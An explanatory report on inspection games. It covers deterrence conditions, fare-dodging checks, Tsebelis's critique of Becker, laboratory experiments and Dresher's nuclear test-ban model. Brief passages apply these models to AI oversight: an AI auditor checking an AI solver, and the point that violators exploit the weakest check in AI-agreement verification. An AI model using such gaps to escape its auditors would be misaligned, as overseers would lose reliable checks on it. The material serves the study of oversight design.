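# Inspection Games: Deterrence under Repeated Decisions and Imperfect Verification

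## The basic inspection game and the condition for deterrence

An inspection game is a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether an inspectee keeps to a rule that the inspectee would gain by breaking. The two might be a conductor and a passenger, a tax office and a taxpayer, or an international agency and a state with nuclear reactors. The inspector can seldom check everything, and the inspectee knows this and plans around it. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes these games from two related problems. One is testing factory products for random faults, which involves no opponent, and the other is a destroyer's hunt for a submarine, which involves an opponent that breaks no rule by hiding.

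The first models addressed Cold War arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, Dresher (1962), at the RAND Corporation, studied an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or seismic events under a nuclear test ban, while the other side may tamper with the source of the sample. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, divide later work into phases. From about 1961 to 1968, researchers mostly studied test bans and paid less attention to measurement error. They then introduced statistical methods in work on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and from 1985 they turned to treaties on missiles, conventional forces and chemical weapons. Researchers have since applied the same models to tax auditing, fare evasion, pollution and homeland security,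 as von Stengel notes in *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014).

### Players, choices and payoffs

In the simplest version of the game, the inspector chooses whether to inspect and the inspectee chooses whether to comply or violate, each without seeing the other's choice. The inspectee gains g from a violation and incurs a penalty F if caught, measured in the same units. For now, a caught violator keeps the gain. An inspection finds an existing violation with detection probability d. Each inspection costs the inspector c, and an undetected violation harms the inspector by h. Both sides receive zero if the inspectee complies and there is no inspection.

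| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects** | A wasted visit. Inspector: −c. Inspectee: 0 | The violation comes to light with probability d. Inspector: −c − (1 − d)·h. Inspectee: g − d·F |
| **Inspector stays away** | Nothing happens. Inspector: 0. Inspectee: 0 | The violation succeeds. Inspector: −h. Inspectee: g |

The entries for an inspected violation are averages, since the inspection may fail to detect it. The inspector's payoffs differ between papers. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), for instance, the inspector receives the fine. These payoffs affect how often a self-interested inspector will inspect, but they don't enter the inspectee's calculation, which involves only g, F and the chance of getting caught.

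The table is worth studying when d·F > g and d·h > c. If the first condition fails, a violation is worthwhile even when an inspection is certain, and if the second fails, no inspection is worth its cost.

### When violation stops paying

Suppose the inspector turns up with probability p. A violator pockets g for sure and loses F with probability p·d, so a violation is worth g − p·d·F on average, against zero for complying. Complying is therefore worth at least as much as violating when

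p·d·F ≥ g.

This is the deterrence condition. At exact equality the inspectee is indifferent, and the usual convention is that an indifferent inspectee complies.

Sometimes the authorities also take the gain back, as when a court confiscates the profits of a fraud. The violator then keeps g only by escaping, which happens with probability 1 − p·d, and the average payoff becomes (1 − p·d)·g − p·d·F. Setting this at or below zero and rearranging gives the forfeiture variant:

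p·d·(F + g) ≥ g.

If the gain from a violation is g = 10 and the penalty is F = 50, deterrence without forfeiture of the gain requires p·d to be at least 10/50, or 0.2. With forfeiture, p·d need only reach 10/60, or about 0.17. In both cases, the less likely an inspection is to detect a violation (d), the more often the inspector must inspect (p).

| Detection probability d | Inspection probability p needed, gain kept | Inspection probability p needed, gain forfeited |
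|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 0.15 | out of reach | out of reach |

In the last row the inspector could come every single time and violation would still pay.

Forfeiture makes a modest difference here because the penalty is five times the gain. If F were only 10, forfeiture would halve the required product, from 1 to 0.5. If F were zero, a caught violator would only hand back the proceeds and be no worse off for having tried, so the condition would hold only with certain detection.

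Economists studying law enforcement reached the same condition. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace it to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and, after a long gap, Gary Becker in 1968. In their notation, a person commits the act if and only if g > p·f, where f is the fine and p is the overall probability of being caught, which is p·d in this report's notation. Because deterrence depends only on the product p·f, a state can raise the fine, spend less on detection and deter exactly as many people as before. In the simplest model, the cheapest policy is therefore the largest fine a person can pay, combined with rare checks. If the inspectee in the example owns only 30, a nominal penalty of 50 is effectively 30, and p·d must be at least a third to deter a violation.

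The rule is still commonly used. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models a regulated firm that complies if and only if k < ρ(F + L), where k replaces the gain, ρ is the probability of detection, F is the penalty and L is an addition to it.

### Why the inspector has to be unpredictable

The p in the condition is the chance of an inspection as the inspectee sees it when deciding, not the average over the year. Suppose that g = 10 and F = 50, inspections find half of all violations, and the inspector visits in four periods out of ten. The condition seems to hold with the average p of 0.4, but if the visits always fall in the first four periods, the inspectee can violate in the other six and gain 60 at no risk. If the inspector instead decides at random and independently before each period, with a 0.4 chance of a visit, the average number of visits is the same,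 but every violation carries a 0.2 chance of losing 50, which cancels the expected profit.

Predictable gaps in where inspectors look weaken deterrence as much as predictable gaps in when they look. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a whole verification regime is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest check, since a rational violator will take the route with the least risk of detection. The estimate assumes that this route is no harder or more expensive for the violator than the others, and it doesn't account for small violations spread over several routes.

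The payoffs also prevent either side from settling on a fixed plan. If the inspector never comes, the inspectee violates, so the inspector does better to come. If inspection is certain, the inspectee complies, so the inspector does better to stay home and save the cost, and the cycle repeats. Von Stengel's games have the same circular structure, which leads both sides to choose at random. The result is a mixed equilibrium, a pair of random strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone. One of the odder properties of this equilibrium, seen in ticket checks, is that a larger penalty lowers the rate of inspection. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) applies this result to the oversight of AI systems.

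An inspector can get out of the circle by moving first, announcing an inspection plan and being bound by it. This is called inspector leadership, or commitment, and Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, consider it a natural fit for the subject. The inspector announces the probability of inspection but not the dates. In the example, if an inspector with d = 0.5 credibly announces p = 0.41, the expected profit from violation becomes slightly negative, so the inspectee has no reason to violate. Von Stengel, following work by Michael Maschler from 1966, finds a similar result over many periods. An inspectee who faces a committed inspector acts legally as long as inspections remain, whereas without commitment it would randomize between legal action and violation.

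The inspector's main difficulty is keeping to the inspections it has announced. Once the announcement has deterred violations, visits find nothing, and an inspector who is free to cancel them will be tempted to. Polinsky and Shavell don't use the word "leader", but their state is one in this sense, because it fixes its enforcement effort and fines before anyone decides whether to offend. An inspector with a fixed number of visits has a further difficulty, which is the starting point of Dresher's game: the inspectee can count the visits.

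### Errors, partial audits and delay

An inspection can miss a violation, with probability 1 − d, or raise a false alarm when there is no violation, with probability α. Misses help the violator, but *Inspector Leadership* (2009) observes that both players want to avoid false alarms. False alarms also weaken deterrence wherever an accusation alone brings the penalty, because an inspectee who complies can still be punished.

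A partial audit examines only some of the items, records or computations that could contain a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a firm's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any given deficient control is then 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit, and 1 − 0.68³, or about 0.69, over three yearly audits, provided that the firm leaves the deficiency in place and the auditor draws a fresh sample each year. The example is used to argue that better checks and better targeting beat more auditors. The arithmetic alone doesn't support that conclusion, because raising coverage by a tenth improves detection as much as raising accuracy by a tenth, and perfect accuracy would lift 0.32 only to 0.40. The argument depends on the claim that automated checks improve detection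 at almost no cost.

The discount factor δ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period relative to this one. It matters whenever the penalty comes later than the gain. With δ = 0.9, a penalty of 50 that falls two periods after the violation counts as 40.5 when the player decides, so the product p·d in the example has to rise from 0.2 to about 0.25 to deter the violation.

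### Deterring, catching and catching in time

People who design inspections tend to confuse three aims: making violation unprofitable, catching violators, and catching them in time to respond. The deterrence condition concerns only the first. In the example, it holds at p·d = 0.2, so a violator would escape four times in five. With a penalty of 500, it holds at 0.02, and 98 violations in 100 would escape. The inspectee still complies because the penalty, though unlikely, is large enough to outweigh the likely gain.

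Avenhaus and Krieger call an inspection system effective if legal behaviour is the inspectee's equilibrium strategy, and efficient if it achieves this at the lowest cost. Neither definition depends on the share of violations caught. An inspector who deters every violation and one who misses every violation both catch no one, so we can't tell them apart by their record of catches.

Inspectors must also detect a violation in time. The response window is the time after a violation starts during which finding it still allows a useful response. Suppose a violation continues from period to period, with an independent 0.2 chance of detection in each. The inspector has a 0.67 chance of finding it within five periods and a 0.89 chance within ten, but if the response window is two periods, the chance of finding it in time is 0.36. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't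 divert nuclear material to weapons, bases its deadlines for detection on how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb components. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, these run from seven days for metallic plutonium to a year for low-enriched uranium. The window can also shrink while an agreement is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two powers, in which the weaker one needs 12 months to catch up in secret at the start of the pause but 5.74 months two years later, because computing power keeps growing.

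In practice, different measures serve these aims. A heavier penalty strengthens deterrence but doesn't raise the chance of detecting a violation. More accurate inspections help with both. Faster analysis of what inspectors collect may help only with the third aim, unless the violator needs time to benefit from the violation. In that case, early detection also reduces the incentive to violate.

### What the condition takes for granted

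The condition assumes a single decision by a risk-neutral inspectee who knows the probabilities and payoffs and will actually be penalized if caught. Real cases depart from each of these assumptions.

Most inspectees decide repeatedly whether to comply. A first offence may bring closer surveillance for years, which makes the true penalty larger than F. But an inspectee who sees when inspections happen learns when the risk of one has passed.

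Outsiders don't know g precisely either. Polinsky and Shavell let the gain vary from person to person, so a given p·d·F deters only those who stand to gain less than that amount. If the expected penalty is 10, someone who stands to gain 12 goes ahead. Avenhaus and Krieger warn that in many applications the payoffs can be estimated only very roughly or not at all. But in the main inspection problems they treat, only the ratio of the violator's gain to the violator's loss has to be known. The same is true of the basic condition, which can be written as p·d ≥ g/F.

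To a risk-neutral inspectee, a one-in-five chance of losing 50 is as bad as a sure loss of 10. A risk-averse inspectee fears the gamble more than the sure loss, so a smaller fine is enough to deter them. Prison may work the other way because, as Polinsky and Shavell point out, doubling a sentence makes it less than twice as bad if most of the disgrace comes in the first weeks. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of his 1968 paper, reports a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the probability of conviction than to the severity of punishment. Under the simple condition, raising either by a tenth has the same effect. If that view is right, offenders either like risk or pay little attention to the size of the penalty.

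Deterrence also depends on how often findings lead to a penalty. If only half of them do, a penalty of 50 deters no more than a certain penalty of 25, and p·d in the example must double to 0.4. A city can enforce a passenger's fine through the courts, but there may be no one to enforce a penalty between states. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists enforcement and ambiguous findings among the challenges that remain even where the verification mechanisms are in place.

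## Ticket checks on public transport and the effect of higher fines

In July 1997, the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported a complaint by Munich's city treasurer that fines collected by ticket inspectors on the region's public transport covered only about half of the inspectors' cost. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) uses this complaint to introduce a model of random ticket checks. He points out that income from fines is a poor guide to how many inspectors a city should employ. A single inspector would catch so many fare dodgers that the fines would easily cover the inspector's cost, but if there were enough inspectors to check everyone, all passengers would buy tickets and there would be no fines to collect.

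### Fares, fines and the cost of a check

Avenhaus models a game between the transport association and a passenger. The passenger either buys a ticket at the fare g or rides without one. The association either checks the passenger, at a cost of c, or doesn't. A dodger saves the fare and, if caught, pays only the fine F. A check always catches a dodger (d = 1), and the association keeps the fines.

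| | Passenger buys a ticket | Passenger rides without one |
|---|---|---|
| **Association checks** | Association: g − c. Passenger: −g | Association: F − c. Passenger: −F |
| **Association doesn't check** | Association: g. Passenger: −g | Association: 0. Passenger: 0 |

As in the basic game, neither side can settle on a fixed choice, so both choose at random. A player who strictly preferred one option would always take it, so each side's probability has to leave the other indifferent between its options.

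A ticket costs the passenger g, and riding without one costs p·F on average, where p is the probability of being checked and F is the fine. These costs are equal when p = g/F. With a fare of 10 and a fine of 50, the association therefore checks one passenger in five. If it checked fewer, no one would pay, and if it checked more, everyone would.

Each check costs the association c and brings in the fine F if the passenger has no ticket. If a share q of passengers ride without a ticket, a check breaks even on average when q·F = c, so q = c/F. With a checking cost of 2 and a fine of 50, q is 4%.

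In equilibrium, the fines therefore exactly cover the cost of the checks, however many checks there are. In Munich, fines covered only half the cost, even though Avenhaus reports that the city's figures roughly satisfied p = g/F. He suggests that habitual dodgers often recognized the inspectors before being checked, and that the inspectors took too little account of how much passengers differ in when, how often and how long they travel. Extending the model to include passengers who forget their monthly tickets at home made no significant difference.

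The example shows that the treasurer's loss isn't necessarily a sign of bad policy. In equilibrium, the association receives 9.60 per passenger in fares and 0.40 in fines, and spends 0.40 on checks, which leaves 9.60. Suppose it instead committed to checking one passenger in five and everyone bought a ticket. It would receive 10 in fares and still spend 0.40 on checks, which again leaves 9.60, although fines would cover none of the cost of the checks.

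### The mixed equilibrium in general

Outside Munich, inspections may miss violations and the fine may go to someone other than the inspector. Let b be the inspector's gain from catching a violator rather than missing the same one. This gain might be a bonus, a fine the inspector keeps, or harm that detection prevents.

The inspectee is indifferent when the deterrence condition holds with exact equality, p·d·F = g, so

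p = g/(d·F).

An inspection costs c and produces a catch with probability q·d, where q is the violation rate. The inspector is indifferent when q·d·b − c = 0, so

q = c/(d·b).

The inspectee's gain and penalty therefore determine how often the inspector inspects, and the inspector's cost and reward determine how often the inspectee violates.

With g = 10, F = 50, d = 0.5, c = 2 and b = 20, the inspector inspects with probability p = 10/25 = 0.4 and the violation rate is q = 2/10 = 0.2. If the penalty doubled to 100 and the inspector kept inspecting with probability 0.4, a violator would lose 10 on average and violations would stop. But then inspections would find nothing, so the inspector would cut back. In the new equilibrium, p = 0.2 and a violator again breaks even. The violation rate is still 0.2, because at that rate the expected benefit of an inspection equals its cost, whatever the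 penalty.

| Change from the example | Inspection probability p | Violation rate q |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Penalty F doubled to 100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Gain g halved to 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Inspection cost c halved to 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Value of a catch b doubled to 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Detection probability d doubled to 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Munich is an exception to the second row. The fine there is also the inspector's reward, so b = F, and doubling the fine halves both checks and fare dodging. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, the inspector also collects the fine, and a caught violator loses the gain too. The violation rate in that model is c/(d·(g + F)), which falls as the fine rises. A higher fine leaves the violation rate unchanged only if it does not change the inspector's payoffs.

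### Tsebelis's case against Becker

In *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, the political scientist Tsebelis (1989) used this property of the equilibrium to attack the economics of crime. In Becker's account, a heavier penalty deters crime. Tsebelis objects that this treats the police like the weather, which is unaffected by whether people carry umbrellas, when the police do respond to how many people speed. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

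In Tsebelis's game between the police and the public, a higher penalty leaves the frequency of violations unchanged in equilibrium and lowers the frequency of enforcement. Rewards for obeying the law have the same effect, so the argument counts against welfare programmes as a means of preventing crime as much as against long sentences. Tsebelis accepts that a higher penalty may well reduce violations at first, but argues that this reduction does not last once the police notice it and enforce the law less often.

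He applies the argument to regulated firms, economic sanctions and supervision within organizations. A manager who can set the penalties would raise them to save on monitoring, without expecting better conduct. Someone who wants fewer violations would instead change the monitors' payoffs, as in the table rows where c falls or b rises.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* derives the same result for two AI models, a solver that produces answers and an auditor that decides whether to have them checked. A heavier penalty for the solver reduces auditing in equilibrium, while the rate of aligned answers depends only on the auditor's payoffs. As a remedy, the paper proposes repeatedly adjusting both models' rewards during training.

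As evidence, Tsebelis cites a 1978 review for the National Academy of Sciences in which Daniel Nagin judged the research insufficient to confirm that penalties deter. Tsebelis calls this support indirect, and it is weak. Studies might find no clear effect because the data are poor, or because legislators toughen penalties where crime is rising, as Tsebelis notes. A more direct test of his theory would be to check whether enforcement drops after penalties rise.

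Within the model, the result also requires a penalty large enough to deter someone who is sure to be inspected, which in the example means that F must exceed 20. With F = 19, everyone violates whatever the inspector does, while with F = 21, one in five violates. Tsebelis acknowledges this when he discusses sanctions, noting that a country always deviates if the penalty is smaller than its gain from the forbidden conduct.

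The result also depends on every inspection costing the same. Each additional inspection may instead cost more than the last, because the inspector has to pay overtime or send staff further afield. Suppose one more inspection costs 5p. At p = 0.4 this is 2, as before, and the violation rate is 0.2. Doubling the penalty lowers p to 0.2, where one more inspection costs only 1 and pays for itself at a violation rate of 0.1. The higher penalty therefore halves violations, even though the inspector cuts back as Tsebelis predicts.

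### Inspectors who can commit

Tsebelis argues that his result also holds if the police move first. He reasons that if they enforced the law more often than in equilibrium, the public would stop violating it, and the police would then want to enforce it less. This assumes that the police can abandon their plan, so the argument doesn't apply to an inspector who is committed to one.

Suppose that b in the example is the harm from an undetected violation. In the mixed equilibrium, the inspector loses 4 on average, from a 0.2 chance of a harm of 20. Committing to an inspection probability of p = 0.41 deters all violations and costs 0.82. With a penalty of 100, p = 0.21 is enough and costs 0.42. Here the higher penalty reduces the inspections needed while violations stay at zero, much as Becker's followers recommend.

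A budget can also fix the inspection rate. If it allows only p = 0.3, a penalty of 50 means an expected loss of 7.5, which is less than the gain of 10, so everyone violates. Doubling the penalty raises the expected loss to 15, and no one violates. Much of the dispute between Tsebelis and Becker therefore depends on whether inspectors are able and willing to change p after the penalty changes.

*Rewarding policemen increases crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) studies a version of the game in which the inspector commits to an inspection rate first, and finds that stronger incentives to enforce the law increase violations. For example, suppose that every violation costs the inspector 5, caught or not, and that each catch earns a bonus. With a bonus of 20, the inspector does best by announcing an inspection rate just above 0.4, which deters everyone and costs 0.8. With a bonus of 40, a rate just below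 0.4 is better for the inspector. Everyone then violates, and the inspector earns 8 in bonuses, less 5 in harm and 0.8 in inspection costs.

This is a reason not to motivate inspectors by paying them for each offender they catch. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* describes a related problem for an authority that delegates monitoring and sees only how many offenders its agent detects. A low count might mean that the agent is lazy or that people are behaving well. In that model, a higher expected punishment can reduce deterrence because the authority can no longer get the agent to monitor as intensively.

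An inspector who stays in the job for a long time may not need a formal commitment. Andreozzi concluded in 2010 that such an inspector, facing boundedly rational offenders, can do as well as one who can commit, provided the inspector looks ahead. If offenders copy whatever has worked recently, an inspector who keeps p above 0.4 makes violators fare worse than everyone else, and violations decline. The inspector has to accept some unprofitable inspections during the decline and keep inspecting after violations become rare, because they would otherwise become profitable again.

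### Repeated encounters, many offenders and imitation

Tsebelis's article drew replies in the same journal the following year. In *Are One-Shot, Two-Person Games Enough?* (1990), an exchange with Tsebelis, William Bianco argues for a repeated game and Peter Ordeshook objects to having only two players.

When the game is repeated, the police have a reason to keep enforcing the law even when they find few offenders, because drivers will notice if they stop. Penalties can also depend on past offences, as in some schemes for controlling pollution. In both cases, the inspector's choice today affects later violations, which cannot happen in a one-shot game.

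Adding more players weakens Tsebelis's result less. No single driver can change how often the police patrol, so each is right to treat the risk as given, as Becker assumes, but the drivers together do affect it. Suppose that their gains from speeding are spread evenly between 0 and 20, with the other numbers as before. The police are still indifferent only when a fifth of drivers speed. A fifth of drivers gain more than 16, so the expected penalty must be 16, which makes p 0.64. If the penalty doubles, p falls to 0.32 and the same fifth of drivers still speed. Each driver makes a definite choice, and none has to randomize to keep the police indifferent.

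Evolutionary versions of the game do not assume that people calculate what to do. In *Inspection and crime prevention*, members of a large population compare their results with other people's and copy what does better. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, let both citizens and inspectors learn this way. At each step, a randomly chosen citizen and inspector play the game, and so do a second citizen and inspector, who serve as their models. A player whose model earned more may switch to the model's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

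With infinitely many players, crime and inspection rise and fall in cycles around the mixed equilibrium. If x is the share of citizens who offend, y is the share of inspectors who inspect, and inspections always detect offences, then crime grows in proportion to x(1 − x)(g − y·F) and inspection grows in proportion to y(1 − y)(b·x − c). When crime is rare, inspectors stop inspecting, so crime becomes profitable and spreads, and inspection then recovers. The two populations keep circling the equilibrium, contrary to Tsebelis's claim that this kind of short-sighted adaptation leads to it.

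In a finite population, chance eventually ends the cycle. Once all citizens follow the same strategy, they have no other strategy to imitate, so the population stays entirely honest or entirely criminal. Ishikawa and Fontanari find that a high penalty makes an entirely honest population much more likely because it changes the shape of the cycle. Penalties barely larger than the gain from crime also suppress crime, and the population is most likely to become entirely criminal at intermediate penalties.

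The result changes again when inspectors are very scarce compared with citizens. The penalty and the gain then have no effect on the outcome, which depends on how common crime is at the start. If crime starts below c/b, inspecting brings a net loss, the few inspectors quickly abandon it, and everyone ends up a criminal. If it starts above c/b, crime dies out.

These findings show that a penalty can matter even when the static equilibrium doesn't depend on it. But they are about which strategy disappears for good, and they assume that people only imitate each other, while real people also experiment. If a town had no crime and its inspectors had stopped inspecting, the first person to try an offence would profit and others would follow. The model excludes that possibility, so it's better evidence about how a population moves away from the equilibrium than about a lasting end to crime.

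### What people do in the laboratory

The sociologist Heiko Rauhut tested the theory with 196 subjects at the University of Leipzig. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) describes the design. Subjects first earned money in a quiz, then half became inspectees and half inspectors for 30 periods. In each period, two inspectees could steal from each other. A theft earned the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. Each inspectee faced one inspector, who could pay 5 points to uncover the inspectee's decision and received 10 for catching a thief.

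The punishment was 6 points for 15 periods and 25 points for the other 15. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one, to separate the effect of punishment from that of practice. In the mixed equilibrium, half of the inspectees steal under either punishment because c/b = 5/10. The higher punishment lowers the equilibrium inspection rate from 83% to 20%.

Inspection fell, but by much less than that, and theft fell too. In early estimates from Rauhut's 2006 conference slides, the higher punishment reduced inspection by 15 percentage points and theft by 21.

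| Effect of raising the punishment from 6 to 25 | Mixed equilibrium | Laboratory estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | Falls by 63 points | Fell by 15 points |
| Theft rate | No change | Fell by 21 points |

The inspectors' behavior explains much of the gap. Under the low punishment they inspected less than the equilibrium predicts, so stealing was profitable, and more than half of the inspectees stole. Under the high punishment they inspected too much, so stealing lost money on average, and fewer than half stole. The inspectees responded sensibly to the inspections they faced, but the inspectors adjusted their inspection rates too little when the punishment changed. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully strategically rational.

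That conclusion may be too strong for an experiment with 15 periods at each level of punishment. Tsebelis's claim concerns behaviour after both sides have adjusted. In the sessions that began with the low punishment, the slides show an upward trend in theft of about 19 points per 15 periods, which suggests that behaviour hadn't settled. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, fitted a learning model to the experiment and found that people learn slowly in inspection games. With more time, the subjects might have moved closer to the equilibrium. But many real inspectors and offenders also meet too rarely to learn quickly, so the laboratory result may predict their behaviour better than the equilibrium does.

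Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested the theory's other prediction with 200 subjects. A bigger reward for catching thieves should reduce theft and leave the inspection rate unchanged. Theft did fall, but inspectors also inspected more. In both experiments, people responded to their opponents' incentives, as the game predicts, but also to their own, as Becker would expect.

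*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) reports an experiment that compared fines for violating a standard with bonuses for meeting it. Game theory predicts that fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. This follows from the equation for q if the inspector collects the fine and pays the bonus, because a fine makes it more valuable to catch a violator, while a bonus makes it more expensive to inspect someone who has complied. Fines did reduce violations in the experiment. *Inducing Good Behaviour*, a research briefing on the experiment by Nosenzo and colleagues, reports that bonuses didn't make subjects in the role of employees work harder. Employers and employees together earned 19% more with fines than with bonuses, although employees earned less with fines than with neither.

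Fines lost their advantage in another experiment, in which Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues let employers decide whether to punish or reward after seeing the results of a round. Sanctions and rewards reduced shirking equally well when employers could use them only after an inspection. When no inspection was required, rewards worked better, and employers who had both instruments relied mainly on rewards.

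A recent experiment also casts doubt on the idea that enforcers monitor less when penalties rise. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 subjects into groups of three. One member of each group could take 1,500 points intended for a charity, and another, the enforcer, chose a detection probability between 25% and 85%, with higher probabilities costing more. If detected, the taker lost the 1,500 points and paid a sanction of between 100 and 1,900 points. Depending on the treatment, the sanction was set by the third member, the enforcer or a random draw.

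In the experiment, enforcers chose higher detection probabilities at higher sanctions when a person had set the sanction, but not when a computer had drawn it at random. Tsebelis's theorem, by contrast, predicts lower detection probabilities at higher sanctions. The experiment doesn't refute the theorem, because its enforcers paid for detection but earned nothing from catching offenders, so they lacked the incentives of Tsebelis's police. But it suggests that some enforcers treat a severe penalty as a sign that the offence deserves attention.

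The takers knew the sanction but not the detection probability, and on average they expected about the same chance of detection at every sanction. They still took less often when the sanction was higher. The regression estimates imply that, among takers who expected weak detection and faced a sanction chosen by the third member, about 74% would take the money at a sanction of 100 and about 32% at 1,300. The game was played only once, so enforcers could not see takers taking less and reduce enforcement in response.

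## Test-ban inspections and the use of few inspections over many periods

Under the nuclear test ban that the great powers discussed in the early 1960s, inspectors might have had only a few visits to use over a long period, and the inspected state would have known how many were left.

An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so seismic records alone left some events unexplained and inspectors needed to visit the sites. The main obstacle was political. Finkelstein (1962), in *Arms inspection*, describes a Soviet government that professed to accept complete control under complete disarmament but refused inspection under a test ban, which would remove no weapons. Soviet military strength depended on secrecy far more than Western strength did. The United States was funding research on better detection methods through Project Vela, whose budget reached $60 million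 in one year. A quota of visits was one way to limit the intrusion, but the inspector then had to decide when to use them.

### Dresher's game

Dresher treated the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains whatever the other loses. The treaty covers n periods, or n suspicious events, and the inspector may inspect m of them. The inspectee may violate once and sees every inspection, so both sides know how many are left. An inspection always finds a violation in the same period, but never one from an earlier period. The inspector receives +1 for catching a violation, −1 if one succeeds and 0 if there is none.

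Let v(n, m) be the value of the game, which is the inspector's average payoff when both sides play as well as they can. If the inspectee complies in the first period, the players face the same game with one period fewer and, if the inspector has used a visit, one inspection fewer. This gives a recursion, in which the inspector's payoffs depend on the values of shorter games:

| | Inspectee complies now | Inspectee violates now |
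|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects now** | v(n − 1, m − 1) | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

If no inspections are left, the inspectee violates safely, so v(n, 0) = −1. If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspector can inspect every period, so the inspectee complies and the value is 0.

For two periods and one inspection, the table becomes:

| | Inspectee complies first | Inspectee violates first |
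|---|---|---|
| **Inspector inspects first** | −1 | +1 |
| **Inspector waits** | 0 | −1 |

The inspector inspects in the first period with probability p. If the inspectee complies in that period, the inspector's average payoff is −p, because an inspectee who has seen the only inspection will violate in the second period. If the inspectee violates in the first period, the average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. The inspector does best by choosing p to make these payoffs equal. Solving −p = 2p − 1 gives p = 1/3 and an average payoff of −1/3 for the inspector. The inspectee also violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

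The inspector therefore saves the inspection for the second period with probability 2/3. An inspection saved until the last period deters the inspectee but catches no violation, so it raises the inspector's payoff from −1 to 0, whereas catching a violation raises it from −1 to +1. Since the gain is half as large in the last period, an inspection then has to be twice as likely. With one inspection over n periods, the probability of inspecting is 1/(n + 1) in each period except the last, where it is 2/(n + 1).

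The general solution is

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. For three periods and one inspection, the numerator is C(2, 1) = 2 and the denominator is 1 + 3 = 4, so the value is −1/2. The recursion agrees. With v(2, 0) = −1 and v(2, 1) = −1/3, the inspector's average is −p − (1 − p)/3 if the inspectee complies first and 2p − 1 if it violates first. These are equal at p = 1/4, where both are −1/2.

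Dresher found the values but not the inspection probabilities, which von Stengel supplied. For ten periods they are:

| Inspections allowed over ten periods | Probability of inspecting in the first period | Value to the inspector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | −0.82 |
| 3 | 0.26 | −0.48 |
| 5 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 7 | 0.48 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.50 | −0.001 |

A violator here gains 1 by escaping and loses 1 by getting caught, so a single violation has no expected gain once the inspection probability p reaches 1/2. Five inspections over ten periods average exactly 1/2, yet the inspector still loses 0.20, entirely because the inspectee can see the inspections and count how many remain. If the inspectee couldn't see them, the inspector could pick five periods at random, every violation would have an even chance of success, and the value would be 0.

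### An inspector who announces the plan

In a real treaty, catching a violation isn't really a win for the inspector, because it means the treaty has failed. *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* (Maschler, 1966) therefore drops the zero-sum assumption. It also lets the inspector announce a random inspection plan in advance. The inspectee can't respond by threatening to violate, since it has already promised to comply.

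Suppose a caught violation in the two-period game gives the inspector a payoff of −1/2, with all other payoffs unchanged. Without an announcement, the inspector still inspects in the first period with probability 1/3, because the inspectee's payoffs are the same. But the inspectee now violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's average payoff falls to −2/3.

If the inspector commits to the same probability of 1/3, the inspectee is indifferent in the first period and, by the usual convention, complies. It violates in the second period only if the inspector has already used the inspection in the first. This happens with probability 1/3, so the inspector's loss is halved to 1/3. The inspectee's average payoff is 1/3 with or without the commitment.

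In the zero-sum version, the inspector gains nothing by announcing the plan, because it guarantees −1/3 even if the inspectee knows it. Commitment helps when both sides would rather avoid a caught violation.

Even then, the inspectee complies only while inspections remain. A committed inspector loses 1 whenever it uses its last inspection before the last period, so the absolute values in the ten-period table are also the probabilities that inspections run out early. With three inspections, that probability is 48%.

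Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could instead fix an overall inspection frequency and use a public randomizing device. If each of the ten periods had an independent chance of inspection just above 1/2, the inspected state wouldn't gain by violating in any period, and the average number of inspections would still be about five. But the state would have to accept more than five inspections about 38% of the time, which a government worried about secrecy might refuse.

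### More than one violation

A state that wants a bomb may steal nuclear material in several stages, with the last theft worth the most because it completes the bomb. Von Stengel extends the game to an inspectee who plans up to k violations with different rewards. The inspectee keeps the reward from each success, and the game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The penalty is proportional to the reward at stake. If every reward and penalty is 1 and the game is again zero-sum, the value is

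−[C(n − 1, m) + C(n − 2, m) + … + C(n − k, m)] / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

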